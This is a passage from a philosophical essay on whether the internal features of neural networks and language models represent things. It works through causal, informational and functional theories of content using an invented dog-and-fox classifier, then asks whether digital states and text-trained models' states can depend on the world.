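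Rupert's theory uses the reverse probability, that a given kind of thing will activate the feature, and "dog" does well by this measure. Dogs activate the feature at a rate of 0.90 and foxes at 0.16, assuming that every picture activates some feature and is therefore included in the rates. "Dog or dim fox" has a rate of 0.85, so it would lose to "dog" even without Rupert's rule that only natural kinds count. The pixel pattern has a rate of 1.00 and would win without that rule.

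The rule is a weak defence. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, point out that Rupert accepts as a natural kind anything useful to a successful science, provided the science isn't itself about mental content. If the pixel pattern is useful to vision science, then the feature represents the pattern. If such patterns never count as natural kinds, then no feature can represent one, which is hard to believe given that researchers have found features for curves in some networks.

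A small group can also change the result. Suppose the eight other pictures that set off the feature were the only wolves in the collection. Wolves would then have a rate of 1.00, and the feature would mean "wolf", although dogs caused 90 of its 114 firings. Rupert has a clause for near-ties, under which, if several kinds have roughly equal rates well above the rest, the symbol refers to all of them. With this clause the feature would mean "dog or wolf", and firing at a wolf would not be an error.

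Artiga and Sebastián object that the clause can't distinguish an ambiguous symbol from one that is regularly misapplied. Their example is the drone fly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. A predator's brain state might respond to both insects equally often. But the predator leaves drone flies alone, which makes sense if the state means "bee" or "dangerous animal" and would be puzzling if it meant "drone fly" or "bee or drone fly".

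### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Some philosophers use it as a criterion of content. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, argues that parts of cognitive neuroscience already rely on the unstated criterion that a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information.

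The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Before anyone looks at a picture, the chance that the feature will fire on it is 0.114, and the entropy is about 0.512 bits. Learning whether the picture shows a dog reduces this. Among the 100 dogs the chance of firing is 0.90, with an entropy of 0.469. Among the other 900 pictures it is 24/900, with an entropy of 0.177. The mutual information is the original uncertainty minus the average that remains:

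$$I(\text{firing; dog}) = 0.512 - (0.10 \times 0.469 + 0.90 \times 0.177) \approx 0.31$$

For "dog or dim fox", the feature fires on 102 of 120 pictures that fit the description and on 12 of 880 that don't:

$$I(\text{firing; dog or dim fox}) = 0.512 - (0.12 \times 0.610 + 0.88 \times 0.104) \approx 0.35$$

The pixel pattern leaves no uncertainty at all, so it scores the full 0.51.

The gap between 0.31 and 0.35 illustrates the disjunction problem. Mutual information favours "dog or dim fox", which includes the feature's likeliest mistakes, but not "dog or fox", which scores only 0.25. Looking contrived is a weak reason to exclude "dog or dim fox", because some contrived-looking properties are exactly what a unit responds to. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) discusses a unit that is active when exactly one of two conditions holds. If each condition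 holds half the time, independently of the other, the unit shares no information with either one but a full bit with "exactly one of the two", which seems to be the right content.

The pixel pattern's score of 0.51 illustrates the distality problem, which would arise whatever numbers we chose. In an ordinary classifier, the pixels determine whether the feature fires, so there is always some property of the pixels, however hard to describe, that is present exactly when the feature fires. No fact about animals can score higher than that property.

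Fodor hoped that dogs cause "dog" through too many different appearances for any one appearance to be the content of "dog". Suppose the 114 pictures fall into three groups of 38, each with its own pixel pattern. Any one pattern then scores about 0.13 bits, below the 0.31 for "dog". But "one of these three patterns" still scores 0.51, so splitting the pattern turns the distality problem into another disjunction problem.

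Mutual information also depends on which pictures are in the collection. Suppose the photographer had taken all 100 foxes in dim light, and the feature had fired on 60 of them, the same proportion as before. The score for "dog" would fall to 0.23 and the score for "dog or fox" would rise to 0.40, although nothing inside the network had changed. Artiga and Sebastián similarly object that, on such theories, killing some bees could change what a predator's brain state represents.

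Philosophers also use the term "mutual information" for a different measure, which Roche and Sober carefully distinguish from this one. It compares the chance of firing given one candidate with the overall chance of firing, without averaging over the pictures where the candidate is absent:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{firing} \mid \text{candidate})}{P(\text{firing})}$$

This gives 2.98 for "dog", 2.90 for "dog or dim fox" and 3.13 for the pixel pattern. Marius Usher used this measure in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), which proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, not whatever did cause it on a given occasion. The measure solves the disjunction problem here because "dog" scores higher than "dog or dim fox", so activation by a dim fox counts as an error. However, the pixel pattern still scores higher than "dog".

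Usher adds that a feature represents dogs only if no other feature is a better sign of them. If the classifier had another feature that fired only on dogs, our feature would not represent dogs. Artiga and Sebastián object that this prevents any two states from having the same content, although brains often represent one thing twice, for example by sight and by sound.

Roche and Sober examined eight basic ways of deriving content from probabilities and 240 combinations of them. Some can solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none can solve both. All but one of the basic theories fail on distality because, if dogs affect the feature only through an image, the image is more closely tied to the feature than the dogs are. On the remaining theory, the content is whatever is most probable given a firing, and this fails on disjunctions for the same reason as Dretske's theory.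 Roche and Sober also found one measure outside the 248, based on squared probabilities, that can solve both problems, but it fails whenever both alternatives make firing more likely, as dogs and dim foxes do here.

Heemskerk's own theory uses a system's functions, along with the probabilities, to narrow the list of candidates. If the classifier's function is to tell species apart, and only single species are on the list, the theory selects "dog", with 0.31 bits. That is the intended answer, but only because the function excluded the pixels and the dim foxes. A supporter must therefore specify the function without relying on what the feature represents.

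Other papers give mutual information a smaller role. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires only that it be above zero, as one of several conditions. The dog feature has about 0.0015 bits of mutual information with "fox", which meets this condition, so the condition excludes very little. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that even high mutual information isn't enough, because a system can have it without any state that stands for the variable in its processing.

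### Two ways to break the dog law

Fodor's conditions concern how the feature's causes depend on one another, which the figures in the table don't measure. Under these conditions, the feature means "dog" only if dimly lit foxes would stop activating it if dogs stopped, but dogs would still activate it if dimly lit foxes stopped. To test this, we have to imagine breaking the law that dogs activate the feature, and in a network there are two quite different ways to break it.

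Suppose the network stayed the same but dogs came to look like tortoises. The feature would no longer fire on dogs, but it would still fire on 12 of the 20 dim foxes, because neither the fox pictures nor the weights would have changed. This means the foxes' power to set off the feature doesn't depend on the dogs' power to do so, so the feature doesn't mean "dog". The pixel pattern would also still set off the feature, so the distality problem returns.

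Altering the dogs in the pictures and running the classifier again would not change its response to a fox, because a classifier normally processes each picture separately. If breaking the law means altering the dogs in this way, no feature's response to dim foxes could depend on its response to dogs in the way Fodor requires.

Alternatively, a researcher could change the weights instead of the dogs. They would look for the smallest change that stops the feature from firing on dogs, and count the dim foxes that still activate it. Then, starting again from the original weights, they would look for the smallest change that stops it from firing on dim foxes, and count the dogs that still activate it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the feature still fires on only 1 of the 20 dim foxes after the first change, but on 85 of the 100 dogs after the second. The foxes' power to activate the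 feature then depends on the dogs' power to do so, and not the other way round, so the foxes count as errors.

This result relies on the word "smallest". Further training could presumably produce a network in which the feature fires on dim foxes and not on dogs, and in that network the dependence would fail. The size of the change in the weights is one measure of how near a possible world is to ours. Another is how little the classifier's other outputs change, and using that measure might give a different answer.

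Changing the weights also doesn't help us decide whether the feature represents dogs or the pixel pattern. If dogs activate the feature only through the pattern, a network that stops responding to the pattern also stops responding to dogs. Likewise, a network that stops responding to those dogs has stopped responding to the pattern in 90 of the 114 pictures that contain it. Neither connection depends asymmetrically on the other, so "dog" doesn't meet Fodor's conditions even when the foxes count as errors.

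### What to conclude when the theories disagree

More pictures wouldn't settle the matter, because the theories don't differ on any number in the table. One option is to accept the answer that repeatedly comes out best, which is that the feature represents the pixel pattern. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) consider a network that classifies a young face with painted-on wrinkles as old. They hold that the network made no mistake from its own point of view, since it had learned to detect wrinkles and the wrinkles were there. By the same reasoning, the dog feature was right all 114 times.

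In their view, a system represents something beyond appearances only if it has expectations about that thing and could discover that they are false. Someone who takes white grains for salt expects them to taste salty, and can check by tasting them. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated a small network with units that signal when such expectations fail. A classifier that processes a single still picture has no comparable way to detect its errors. This is a principled reason for saying that the feature represents the pixels, but the standard is demanding, because it implies that an animal too simple to detect its own mistakes never makes any.

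In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan doubts that there is a single right answer. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, and its visual state could represent a fly, food, a fly-or-pellet, or a small dark moving thing. She calls looking for the one correct candidate "something of a fool's errand" because no natural relation singles one out.

Egan's alternative separates a scientific theory from the way scientists present it. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing applies a mathematical filter that helps locate sharp changes in brightness. The filter would compute the same function if it were part of an ear. Egan argues that the mathematics, together with facts about how light behaves around us, explains how the filter helps an animal see. She calls the claim that the filter represents edges an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the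 ability we wanted to understand.

She illustrates this with a story about a textbook. A visual mechanism on Earth responds to the edges of objects. An identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, responds to shadows. An editor who wants to sell one book on both planets has the author say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both. Nothing is scientifically wrong with this description, but readers on Earth find it less helpful and sales fall.

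"Dog or dim fox" is a description of the same sort, and on Egan's view the choice between it and "dog" depends partly on who is describing the network. A company that makes an app for finding lost dogs can reasonably call ours a dog feature, and a farmer who wants to keep foxes and dogs away from chickens can describe it differently. Whether firing on a fox is a mistake depends on which task we have in mind. Egan still requires that the content suit the way the system uses the state, so the typing error that relabels a dog feature "cat" remains an error.

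In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) define what an internal state represents as whatever a chosen procedure recovers from it, and misrepresentation as a mismatch with a chosen standard of what is really there. A procedure that reports "dog" whenever our feature fires would misrepresent 24 pictures. In their network experiments, the procedure reconstructed the input, so the same activations would represent an image under that procedure and an animal under another.

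Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies to Egan that some scientific explanations need content. The main example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of cells in monkeys' brains that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell's response was close to the dot product of those numbers with the cell's own direction, the same operation as $v \cdot a$ in a network. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both types compute the same function, so the researchers must be distinguishing them by content.

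Egan could answer that cells with different directions compute different functions. Heemskerk responds that no mathematical principle explains why a direction has its particular numbers, so we have to mention what the cell responds to in the world. But Egan's theory already includes facts about what a state normally varies with, so having to mention them wouldn't by itself force her to accept content.

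Heemskerk's better argument is that a state can represent only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can use, a limit that doesn't depend on the experimenter's interests. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals respond the same way to any rate of 50 or more. An experimenter could use the neuron's firing rate to tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain couldn't.

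This account doesn't clearly favour "dog" as the content of the classifier's feature. Where later layers register only whether the feature fires, they can't use it to tell a dog from a dimly lit fox. Heemskerk also concedes that calling Chang and Tsao's cells representations of "faces" is only a gloss, because the study precisely defines shape and appearance but not a face. By that standard, "dog" is also a gloss, and the theory should describe the feature's content as some measurable arrangement of shapes. Even then, the distality problem remains, because Chang and Tsao took their measurements from photographs, so the cells could represent either the shape of a face or the shape of its image.

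Another view is that the feature's content is real but not fully determinate. Heemskerk quotes William Ramsey's view that "some degree of indeterminacy is to be expected and should be tolerated", and argues that content need only be as precise as anything else scientists test. On this view, it is a fact that the feature doesn't stand for floppy disks, but there may be no fact about whether it stands for dogs or for dogs and dim foxes. Unlike on Egan's view, nobody's interests have to settle the question.

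A researcher can't state the feature's error rate without first deciding which candidate in the table it stands for. If the feature means "dog", it fired wrongly on 24 pictures and missed 10 dogs. If it means "dog or dim fox", it fired wrongly on 12 pictures and missed 18 dogs or dim foxes. If it means the pixel pattern, it made no errors. Some indeterminacy is harmless, such as that between "dog" and "undetached dog parts", because every picture of a dog is also a picture of undetached dog parts and the choice would never change the number of errors.

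## Whether states of a digital computer can meet the causal requirement

A mercury thermometer and a digital one can give the same reading, but their connections to the temperature look different. Mercury expands as it warms, so the height of the column follows from physics. The digital thermometer might store a reading of 21 degrees as 00010101, which is 21 in binary, in a register, a row of on-off switches. No law of physics links 21 degrees to that pattern of switches, and an engineer could have chosen another code.

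This suggests an argument that digital states represent nothing in their own right:

1. A state represents something only if a law connects the two.
2. A coding convention, and no physical law, connects a digital state with what it stands for.
3. So digital states represent nothing, except to the people who use the code.

If the argument worked, it would apply to every feature of every network run on an ordinary computer, so nobody would need to examine the features one by one.

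### Fodor's remark about analog machines

A remark by Fodor seems to support the claim about convention. Müller quotes him as saying that a machine is analog if its input-output behaviour "instantiates a physical law" and digital otherwise. The remark comes from an unpublished 1973 paper by Fodor and Ned Block, which *On some fundamental distinctions of computationalism* (Demopoulos 1987) lists as "privately circulated".

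*The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind* (Epp, 1993) explains that Fodor and Block had a different purpose, which was to separate processes that psychology explains by rules and representations from those that biology or physics can explain. They put digital machines on the psychological side. They took the lack of a physical law as a sign that a machine uses representations, which is nearly the reverse of the argument's conclusion. In 1986 Fodor similarly proposed that an animal has representations if it can respond selectively to properties that appear in no law, such as being a crumpled shirt.

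Müller finds the remark plausible because of how machines sort continuous quantities into types. Physical laws determine how the needle of an analog speedometer moves with the car's speed, but a digital display has to treat one range of speeds as 50 and the next as 51. He thinks we can't describe this sorting without mentioning what the display is for. He doesn't conclude from this that the display fails to represent the speed. In his example of a railway station, one central signal can move the hand of one clock a step and raise the digit on another by one, so the hand and the digit have the same connection to the time of day.

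### Codes, circuits and laws

Demopoulos objected that the electrical behaviour of any single digital computer does fall under physical laws, but that different computers lack a shared physical description. A laptop and a machine made of gears can both multiply 23 by 47, but no principle of physics captures what they have in common. He therefore applied the distinction between analog and digital to classes of machines, and called a class digital if only a computational description covers what all its members do. Epp notes the odd consequence that analog computers made of different materials count as digital as a class, since they can also multiply 23 by 47, while each digital computer taken singly counts as analog.

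The argument about representation has a serious problem, because a feature fires in a particular machine on a particular occasion, and in that machine physical laws do link the input to the state.

A digital thermometer's use of a code doesn't break the causal link between the temperature and its internal state. A sensor's electrical resistance changes with the temperature, and a circuit converts that resistance into a pattern of switches. Once the circuit exists, 21 degrees causes 00010101 whether or not anyone remembers the code. Rewriting the manual so that 00010101 meant 35 would not change the switches. Someone would have to alter the circuit to make 21 degrees cause a different pattern. A mercury thermometer also relies on a convention, since somebody had to decide whether to mark the glass in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Kuczynski's 2006 paper on the idea of form in computing describes logic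 machines in the same way. Engineers can build an environment in which the symbols for "P or Q" and "not Q" lead to the symbol for "P", although every step is a physical process.

The law also probably doesn't have to be a law of physics. Physics has no law about dogs, so if causal theories required one, nobody's thoughts would be about dogs. The laws Fodor had in mind are like those of biology or psychology, which hold other things being equal. Such laws must still cover what would happen as well as what does. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates this with gravity. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, the attraction would not be a law. Anyone who accepts laws like those of biology or psychology for brains but requires laws of physics for computers needs to explain why.

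A neural network does very well by this measure. Once its weights are fixed, each activation vector is a function of the input, so a feature has a definite activation for every input the network can accept. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token passages, and the feature has a definite activation for each of them, even though people will never write most of them.

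A mathematical function isn't a cause, though. *Computational Implementation* (2016) describes computational models as abstract entities that exist outside space and time and don't interact causally. The input affects a chip, which computes the function only other things being equal, since a power cut or a damaged memory cell would stop it. Laws about brains have similar exceptions.

### Sampling and rounding

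Usually, a separate step draws a language model's next token at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities, and adds it to the text. Suppose a prompt asks for a pet, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. The draw comes after the activations that produced these probabilities, so it can't affect them, but it does affect the activations at the next position, which will differ depending on whether the token was "dog" or "cat".

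Those later activations are still a fixed function of the text so far. They are less tightly connected to the original prompt, but they can carry information, because Dretske's condition concerns what a state guarantees about its source. A state that could occur only after the word "dog" would carry the information that "dog" was in the text, however unlikely the draw had been. The draws usually come from a pseudorandom generator, so the process is deterministic if we count the generator's seed as part of the input.

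Computers store numbers with limited precision, and this rounding turns a smooth function into one with many tiny steps. Fodor and Block, as Epp quotes them, thought the difference between continuous and discrete machines "a very trivial one", because lowering a continuous machine's sensitivity can make it discrete. A thermometer that shows only whole degrees, for example, still responds to the temperature.

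Rounding can also make the result depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept three significant figures, 1000 + 4 would round to 1000, and adding another 4 would give 1000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, 1000 + 8 would round to 1010. Chips that perform many additions at once may not always do so in the same order, so the same passage can produce slightly different activations on different runs. A feature close to its threshold might fire on one run and not on the next.

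This makes the generalisation less strict, but brains are far noisier than chips, and nobody concludes from their noise that neurons don't depend on what the eyes receive. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, thinks it implausible that a mind's proper functioning could depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity in the brain, because background noise would mask such small differences.

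### Müller on function and meaning

Müller's own account relies on function rather than laws. A digital state, he says, is an instance of a type, as a mark on paper can be an instance of the letter T. The mark is a T because that is its function. Having the right shape isn't enough, since ants could walk in the shape of a T by accident. While a car is running, the engine warning light's being off has the function of indicating that the engine temperature is fine. The light's being off is not a digital state if the ignition is off, or if somebody fitted the light as decoration.

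On this account, a digital state represents something if states of its type have the function of representing. Many states in ordinary computers have other functions and represent nothing.

The account fits the bits inside a chip, because engineers designed the circuits so that one range of voltages counts as 1 and another as 0. It is harder to apply to features, because no engineer assigned a type to a direction that a network learned in training. The bits that store an activation vector can therefore have clear functions while the direction's function, if it has one, is still unknown.

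Müller ends by discussing the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He writes that "The Turing machine computes, but its computations mean nothing to it," and adds that they are operations on numbers only to us. He was replying to philosophers who hold that computing requires meaning, among them Kuczynski, who had concluded that a Turing machine isn't really computing. Müller's conclusion is about whether machines understand their states, not whether those states represent anything. He uses the warning light as an example of a digital state that represents, though an overheated engine presumably means nothing to the car. In the same way, a state could represent dogs even if the machine understood nothing.

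It is also possible to doubt that users supply all the content of a machine's states. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Robert Cummins imagines an adding machine with crossed display wires. Users would say that the display was scrambled, and Cummins argues that this makes sense only if the display states have meanings in the machine that differ from their conventional ones. In his view, a state represents five because of its place in the machine's adding. If $g$ is the function that takes button presses to displays, there has to be a mapping $I$ from the machine's states to numbers such that

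$$g(x) = y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad +(I(x)) = I(y)$$

This makes the content independent of labels, but it doesn't select a single content. If one mapping works, so does the mapping that doubles every number, since $2m + 2n = 2(m + n)$. The state that represents five on the first mapping represents ten on the second. Cummins accepts that this kind of representation is relative to a target, so he could say that the machine simulates both. A causal link could narrow the choice. If the machine were connected to a turnstile and five visitors put it into a certain state, that would be a reason to say the state stands for five visitors and not ten.

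### Searle's wall and Chalmers's reply

A more radical objection is that a computer has digital states only in relation to an observer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) compares computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer can consist of almost anything, even cats, mice and cheese, as long as somebody can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Searle concludes that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", where syntax means the symbols and the rules for handling them. He says that the molecules in the wall behind him move in some pattern that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, so the wall is running WordStar on the standard definition of computation.

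This would undermine any claim that a digital state depends causally on dogs, because the state would exist only under somebody's interpretation.

Hilary Putnam argued that a rock runs any simple program, because we can choose labels to fit whatever it does. For example, if a program alternates between states A and B, we call the rock's condition in the first minute A, in the second minute B, in the third A, and so on. Chalmers replies that matching a pattern of events is much too easy to count as implementing a program, which also requires reliable transitions. The system would have to go to B if it were in state A, however it got there, and the same must be true of every transition in the program, including those that never occur on a given run.

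Chalmers found that even this condition is too weak, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough positions would meet it for any program that takes no input and whose states have no parts. He therefore requires the system's states to have parts that can vary independently and affect one another as the program specifies. With 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each, there are $10^{1000}$ states, and each must lead to the correct next state. He puts the chance that an arbitrary system would meet this requirement at less than one in $(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}$. His definition excludes walls, though it still admits some imaginary systems that grow explosively at every step, which he counts as a flaw.

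*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same series of states as a given program does on a given run. This may be a problem for people who think running a program is enough for a mind, but it doesn't help the argument against digital representation, because a lawful dependence involves more than one series of events. A wall whose molecules happened to match a network's activations on a picture of a dog would not have responded differently to a picture of a cat.

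Searle has an answer to Chalmers. He allows that a definition with causal conditions might exclude the wall, but he thinks calling a process a computation would still involve interpreting it. He compares this with chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair unless somebody uses it as one.

Even if he is right about the word "computation", the causal requirement is only that a physical state depend on something, and he grants that a brain could contain a discoverable physical pattern that matches a program. Tree rings depend on the years of a tree's growth, whether or not anyone calls the tree a computer. A network's activations can depend on its input in the same way, even if it takes an observer to describe the process as computing.

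Chalmers draws a related distinction between a program, which is abstract, and its implementation, which is a physical system with causes and effects. He thinks theories of computation and theories of content should both rest on causation. But he says it is still an open question how an implementation gets its content, as it is for brains.

### Whether a direction can be a cause

Features raise a difficulty that the thermometer doesn't, because a direction in activation space isn't a component of the computer. An activation vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, and a direction may involve all of them. The number $v \cdot a$ that measures the feature may never be stored. We might therefore suspect that only the bits cause anything and that the direction is just a way of describing them.

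David Lewis, whose account of digital representation Epp discusses, had considered the simpler case of a 36-bit register. Each bit is a voltage, but the pattern of voltages, rather than any single voltage, represents the number in the register. Lewis took this to be typical of digital representation. Patterns of voltage are as physical as single voltages, though harder to describe in the language of physics. Egan similarly says that representational vehicles are not physical state types, and that even calling something a symbol or a node in a network involves abstraction.

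Chalmers's conditions for implementation needn't exclude features that are directions, because a feature needn't be one of the parts into which he divides a system's state. He says that in neural networks, patterns of activity over many units carry content, and the units themselves may have none. Directions do seem to fail as parts, because he requires each part to occupy its own physical region, and directions overlap. If a network has more directions than entries, they also can't all vary independently. He admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move values from place to place.

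A small example shows how a direction can matter causally. Suppose a vector has two entries, and a unit in the next layer responds to the weighted sum $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) differ in both entries but have the same effect on the unit, because the sum is 2.6 for each. Raising the sum to 3.6 changes the unit's input, no matter how the increase is divided between the entries. An explanation of what this unit does should therefore cite the sum, since each entry matters only through its contribution to the sum.

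Searle would say that the sum has no causal powers beyond those of the circuits. That is true, but a higher-level property can explain an event without having extra causal powers. For example, a loaded tray that sticks out over the edge of a table tips when its centre of mass passes the edge. The centre of mass has no causal powers beyond those of the tray and the glasses on it, yet few people would deny that its position explains why the tray fell. Researchers who work on causal abstraction study when such higher-level descriptions of a network are accurate.

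Some directions have no such effect. In the example, moving from (3, 1) to (2.2, 1.6) leaves the sum at 2.6, so if this unit were the only one that took the vector as input, the change would not affect the rest of the network. Researchers can compute $v \cdot a$ for any $v$, but calling the result a feature doesn't make it affect what the network does next.

The causal requirement, however, concerns what brings a state about, so even a useless direction meets it. The value of a randomly chosen direction would still depend on the input, for every possible input. Digital states can therefore have a lawful connection with the input, but that connection is so easy to have that it can't explain why one direction is a dog feature and another represents nothing in particular. A connection with the input also doesn't guarantee one with the world. If someone disconnected the digital thermometer's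 sensor and typed numbers into its circuit, 00010101 would depend just as lawfully on the typing but no longer on the temperature.

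## Whether a text-trained model's states depend on the world or only on text

A language model trained only on text is much like the thermometer with the disconnected sensor, because people typed nearly everything in its training data. But they had reasons for what they typed, and one reason people write "dog" is that there are dogs. The model's states might therefore depend on dogs through the people who write about them.

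### From a dog to an activation vector

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes a causal chain from the world to human practice, then to language, to training data, to a model's weights and finally to its internal states. For example, a dog barks at a postman, and a neighbour who sees it posts a complaint online. A developer's software copies the complaint into a training set and splits it into tokens. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. When someone asks the model about dogs months later, it computes activation vectors from the question and its weights.

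We can write the last two steps as functions. Training turns a body of text $D$ and a random starting point $s$ into weights $W$, and the network with those weights turns a prompt $x$ into an activation vector $a$:

$$W = T(D, s), \qquad a = f_W(x)$$

Dogs don't appear in either equation, so they can affect $a$ only through the training text or the current prompt.

The first route is historical. If dogs purred, people would have written about purring dogs, the weights would be different, and the activations on "My dog is making a noise" might be different too. This is a causal dependence on the world, but only as people had described it before training ended. What dogs do afterwards doesn't change the weights unless developers train the model again.

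The second route goes through the prompt. Suppose someone types "There is a dog in my kitchen". The activations are the same whether the kitchen contains a dog or not, because the tokens are the same. A prompt such as "The capital of Poland is Lisbon" is a little different, since it conflicts with most of the training text and the activations could reflect that conflict. But the weights contain no trace of what is in somebody's kitchen today. Once the weights and the prompt are fixed, the dog makes no difference to the probability of any activation:

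$$P(a \mid x, W, \text{dog in kitchen}) = P(a \mid x, W)$$

### Why the distality problem is worse for text

The feature in the invented image classifier shared slightly more mutual information with the pixel pattern (0.51 bits) than with dogs (0.31 bits).

We can do the same calculation for text, again with invented numbers. Suppose a feature in a language model is active on every prompt that contains the word "dog" and on no others. Out of 1,000 prompts, 100 contain the word, and 30 of the people who wrote those had a dog in the room. Another 90 people had a dog in the room but wrote prompts without the word. When the feature is active, the chance that the writer is near a dog rises from 0.12 to 0.30. The feature carries about 0.02 bits of information about whether a dog is present and 0.47 bits about whether the word is present, roughly 25 times as much.

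Words are often only loosely tied to the world because people can write about whatever they like. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether a model's states might correlate with words, which in turn correlate with things. Williams considers it a significant hurdle that words are often "radically decoupled from occurrences of their referents". People write about absent dogs, dead dogs and dogs in novels, whereas a dog usually has to be in front of a camera to appear in a photograph.

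A defender could say that the dog in the room is the wrong dog. A passage about a childhood pet depends on that pet, even if it died decades ago, and the feature can depend on the pet through the passage. This reply relies on the writer's meaning to identify the right dog, but that isn't circular if a theory explains the writer's thoughts before it explains the model's states. The reply would improve the score for dogs, but it would not help with passages about invented dogs, which activate the feature just as well.

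Fodor's reply to the distality problem was that a simple symbol can't mean an endless list of appearances. A feature might respond to an endless list of texts, including "dog", the German "Hund" and "the animal that bit the postman", but the phrase "passage about dogs" describes them all. If dogs died out tomorrow, people would still write about them and the feature would still respond. If the feature stopped responding to passages about dogs, dogs would have no other way to affect it. By Fodor's conditions, the feature therefore means passages about dogs. He can't reply that people would never have written about dogs if dogs hadn't existed, because he requires the dependence to hold at a single time, not through history.

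### Learning from other people's words

Many people find it obvious that a system trained only on text can't refer to things. In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It may reply sensibly about coconuts, but it has never had any way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

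Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026) that the octopus thought experiment is misleading. They ask whether a model's vectors can be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them, and call this connection referential grounding. Researchers also use "grounding" for other relations, such as the link between the word "football" and remembered sensations of kicking. Coelho Mollo and Millière set these aside because a link between two representations doesn't explain how either one connects with the world.

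Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world through causal connections, and training or evolution must have selected the state for carrying it. The first condition bears on the causal requirement, and they think text-trained models meet it indirectly. Writers perceive things and act on them, so their writing has what Coelho Mollo and Millière call the "imprint" of the world. Even word order can reflect events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order in which Caesar came, saw and conquered.

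People also rely on indirect connections. Most people can think about enriched uranium, though hardly anyone has been near it. In a Brains Blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the examples of quarks and ancient cities, which we learn about from books, diagrams and instruments. A language model would be one more link in a chain of testimony. They add that a model depends entirely on testimony, which they consider a substantial difference from people.

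They also deny that this dependence makes the content of a model's states derived in the way a road sign's content is. A student who learns about uranium from a teacher can think about it because of the teacher, but the teacher doesn't have to keep interpreting the student's thoughts for them to be about uranium.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands direct contact with each thing a system represents, but it is less convincing for a system that has no direct contact with anything. A student who hears about uranium already has ideas of metal, weight and illness, some of which came from handling things and being ill. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters. We can learn any one word from a dictionary, but it doesn't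 follow that we could learn all of them that way.

They could answer that Harnad's learner is trying to work out what the characters mean, which their theory doesn't require for representation. On their view, neurons in the visual cortex can represent edges without understanding anything about them. So the dictionary example may show that a model trained on text couldn't understand that text, and still leave open whether the model's states carry information about the world and have the function of doing so.

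Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that theories of this kind gained their credibility from cases involving animals. For example, a frog goes hungry if its visual cells respond to shadows instead of flies. Cojocariu argues that a language model has no such "proximal coupling" with flies, only an "inherited ancestry" that leads back to people who had it. Children, like frogs, have this coupling, since they can pick out cats before they know the word, which then attaches to an existing connection.

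The contrast is real, and it is similar to the one between a model's prompt and its weights. But causal history is sometimes enough for a causal theory. The rings in Stampe's stump represent the tree's age because there would have been more of them if the tree had lived longer. A model's weights depend on the past in a similar way. That dependence could support content about what dogs are generally like or which city was the capital of Poland, but not about whether there is a dog in the kitchen now.

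Two readers of the Brains Blog post raised a more general doubt. The first, Wolfgang Stegemann, wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes changes nothing in principle. He argued that meaning comes from the people who write the training text, set the training targets and interpret the output. His objection only partly applies to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who say explicitly that a state can have content in a system that understands nothing. If causal relations can never add up to meaning, his argument would also rule out meaning in brains, which seem to consist of cells and chemicals in causal relations. The second reader, Wojciech Kryszak, agreed with Stegemann but asked how the brain's chemistry acquires meaning.

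Kryszak also pointed out that engineers choose the internal states of a simple controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady heat, because those states guide successful behaviour. If the controller's states don't have content, it is hard to see why a language model's should. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents the temperature, since they don't think representation requires a mind. But then the claim that a language model's states have content would be less interesting than it sounds.

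### Reference through a community of speakers

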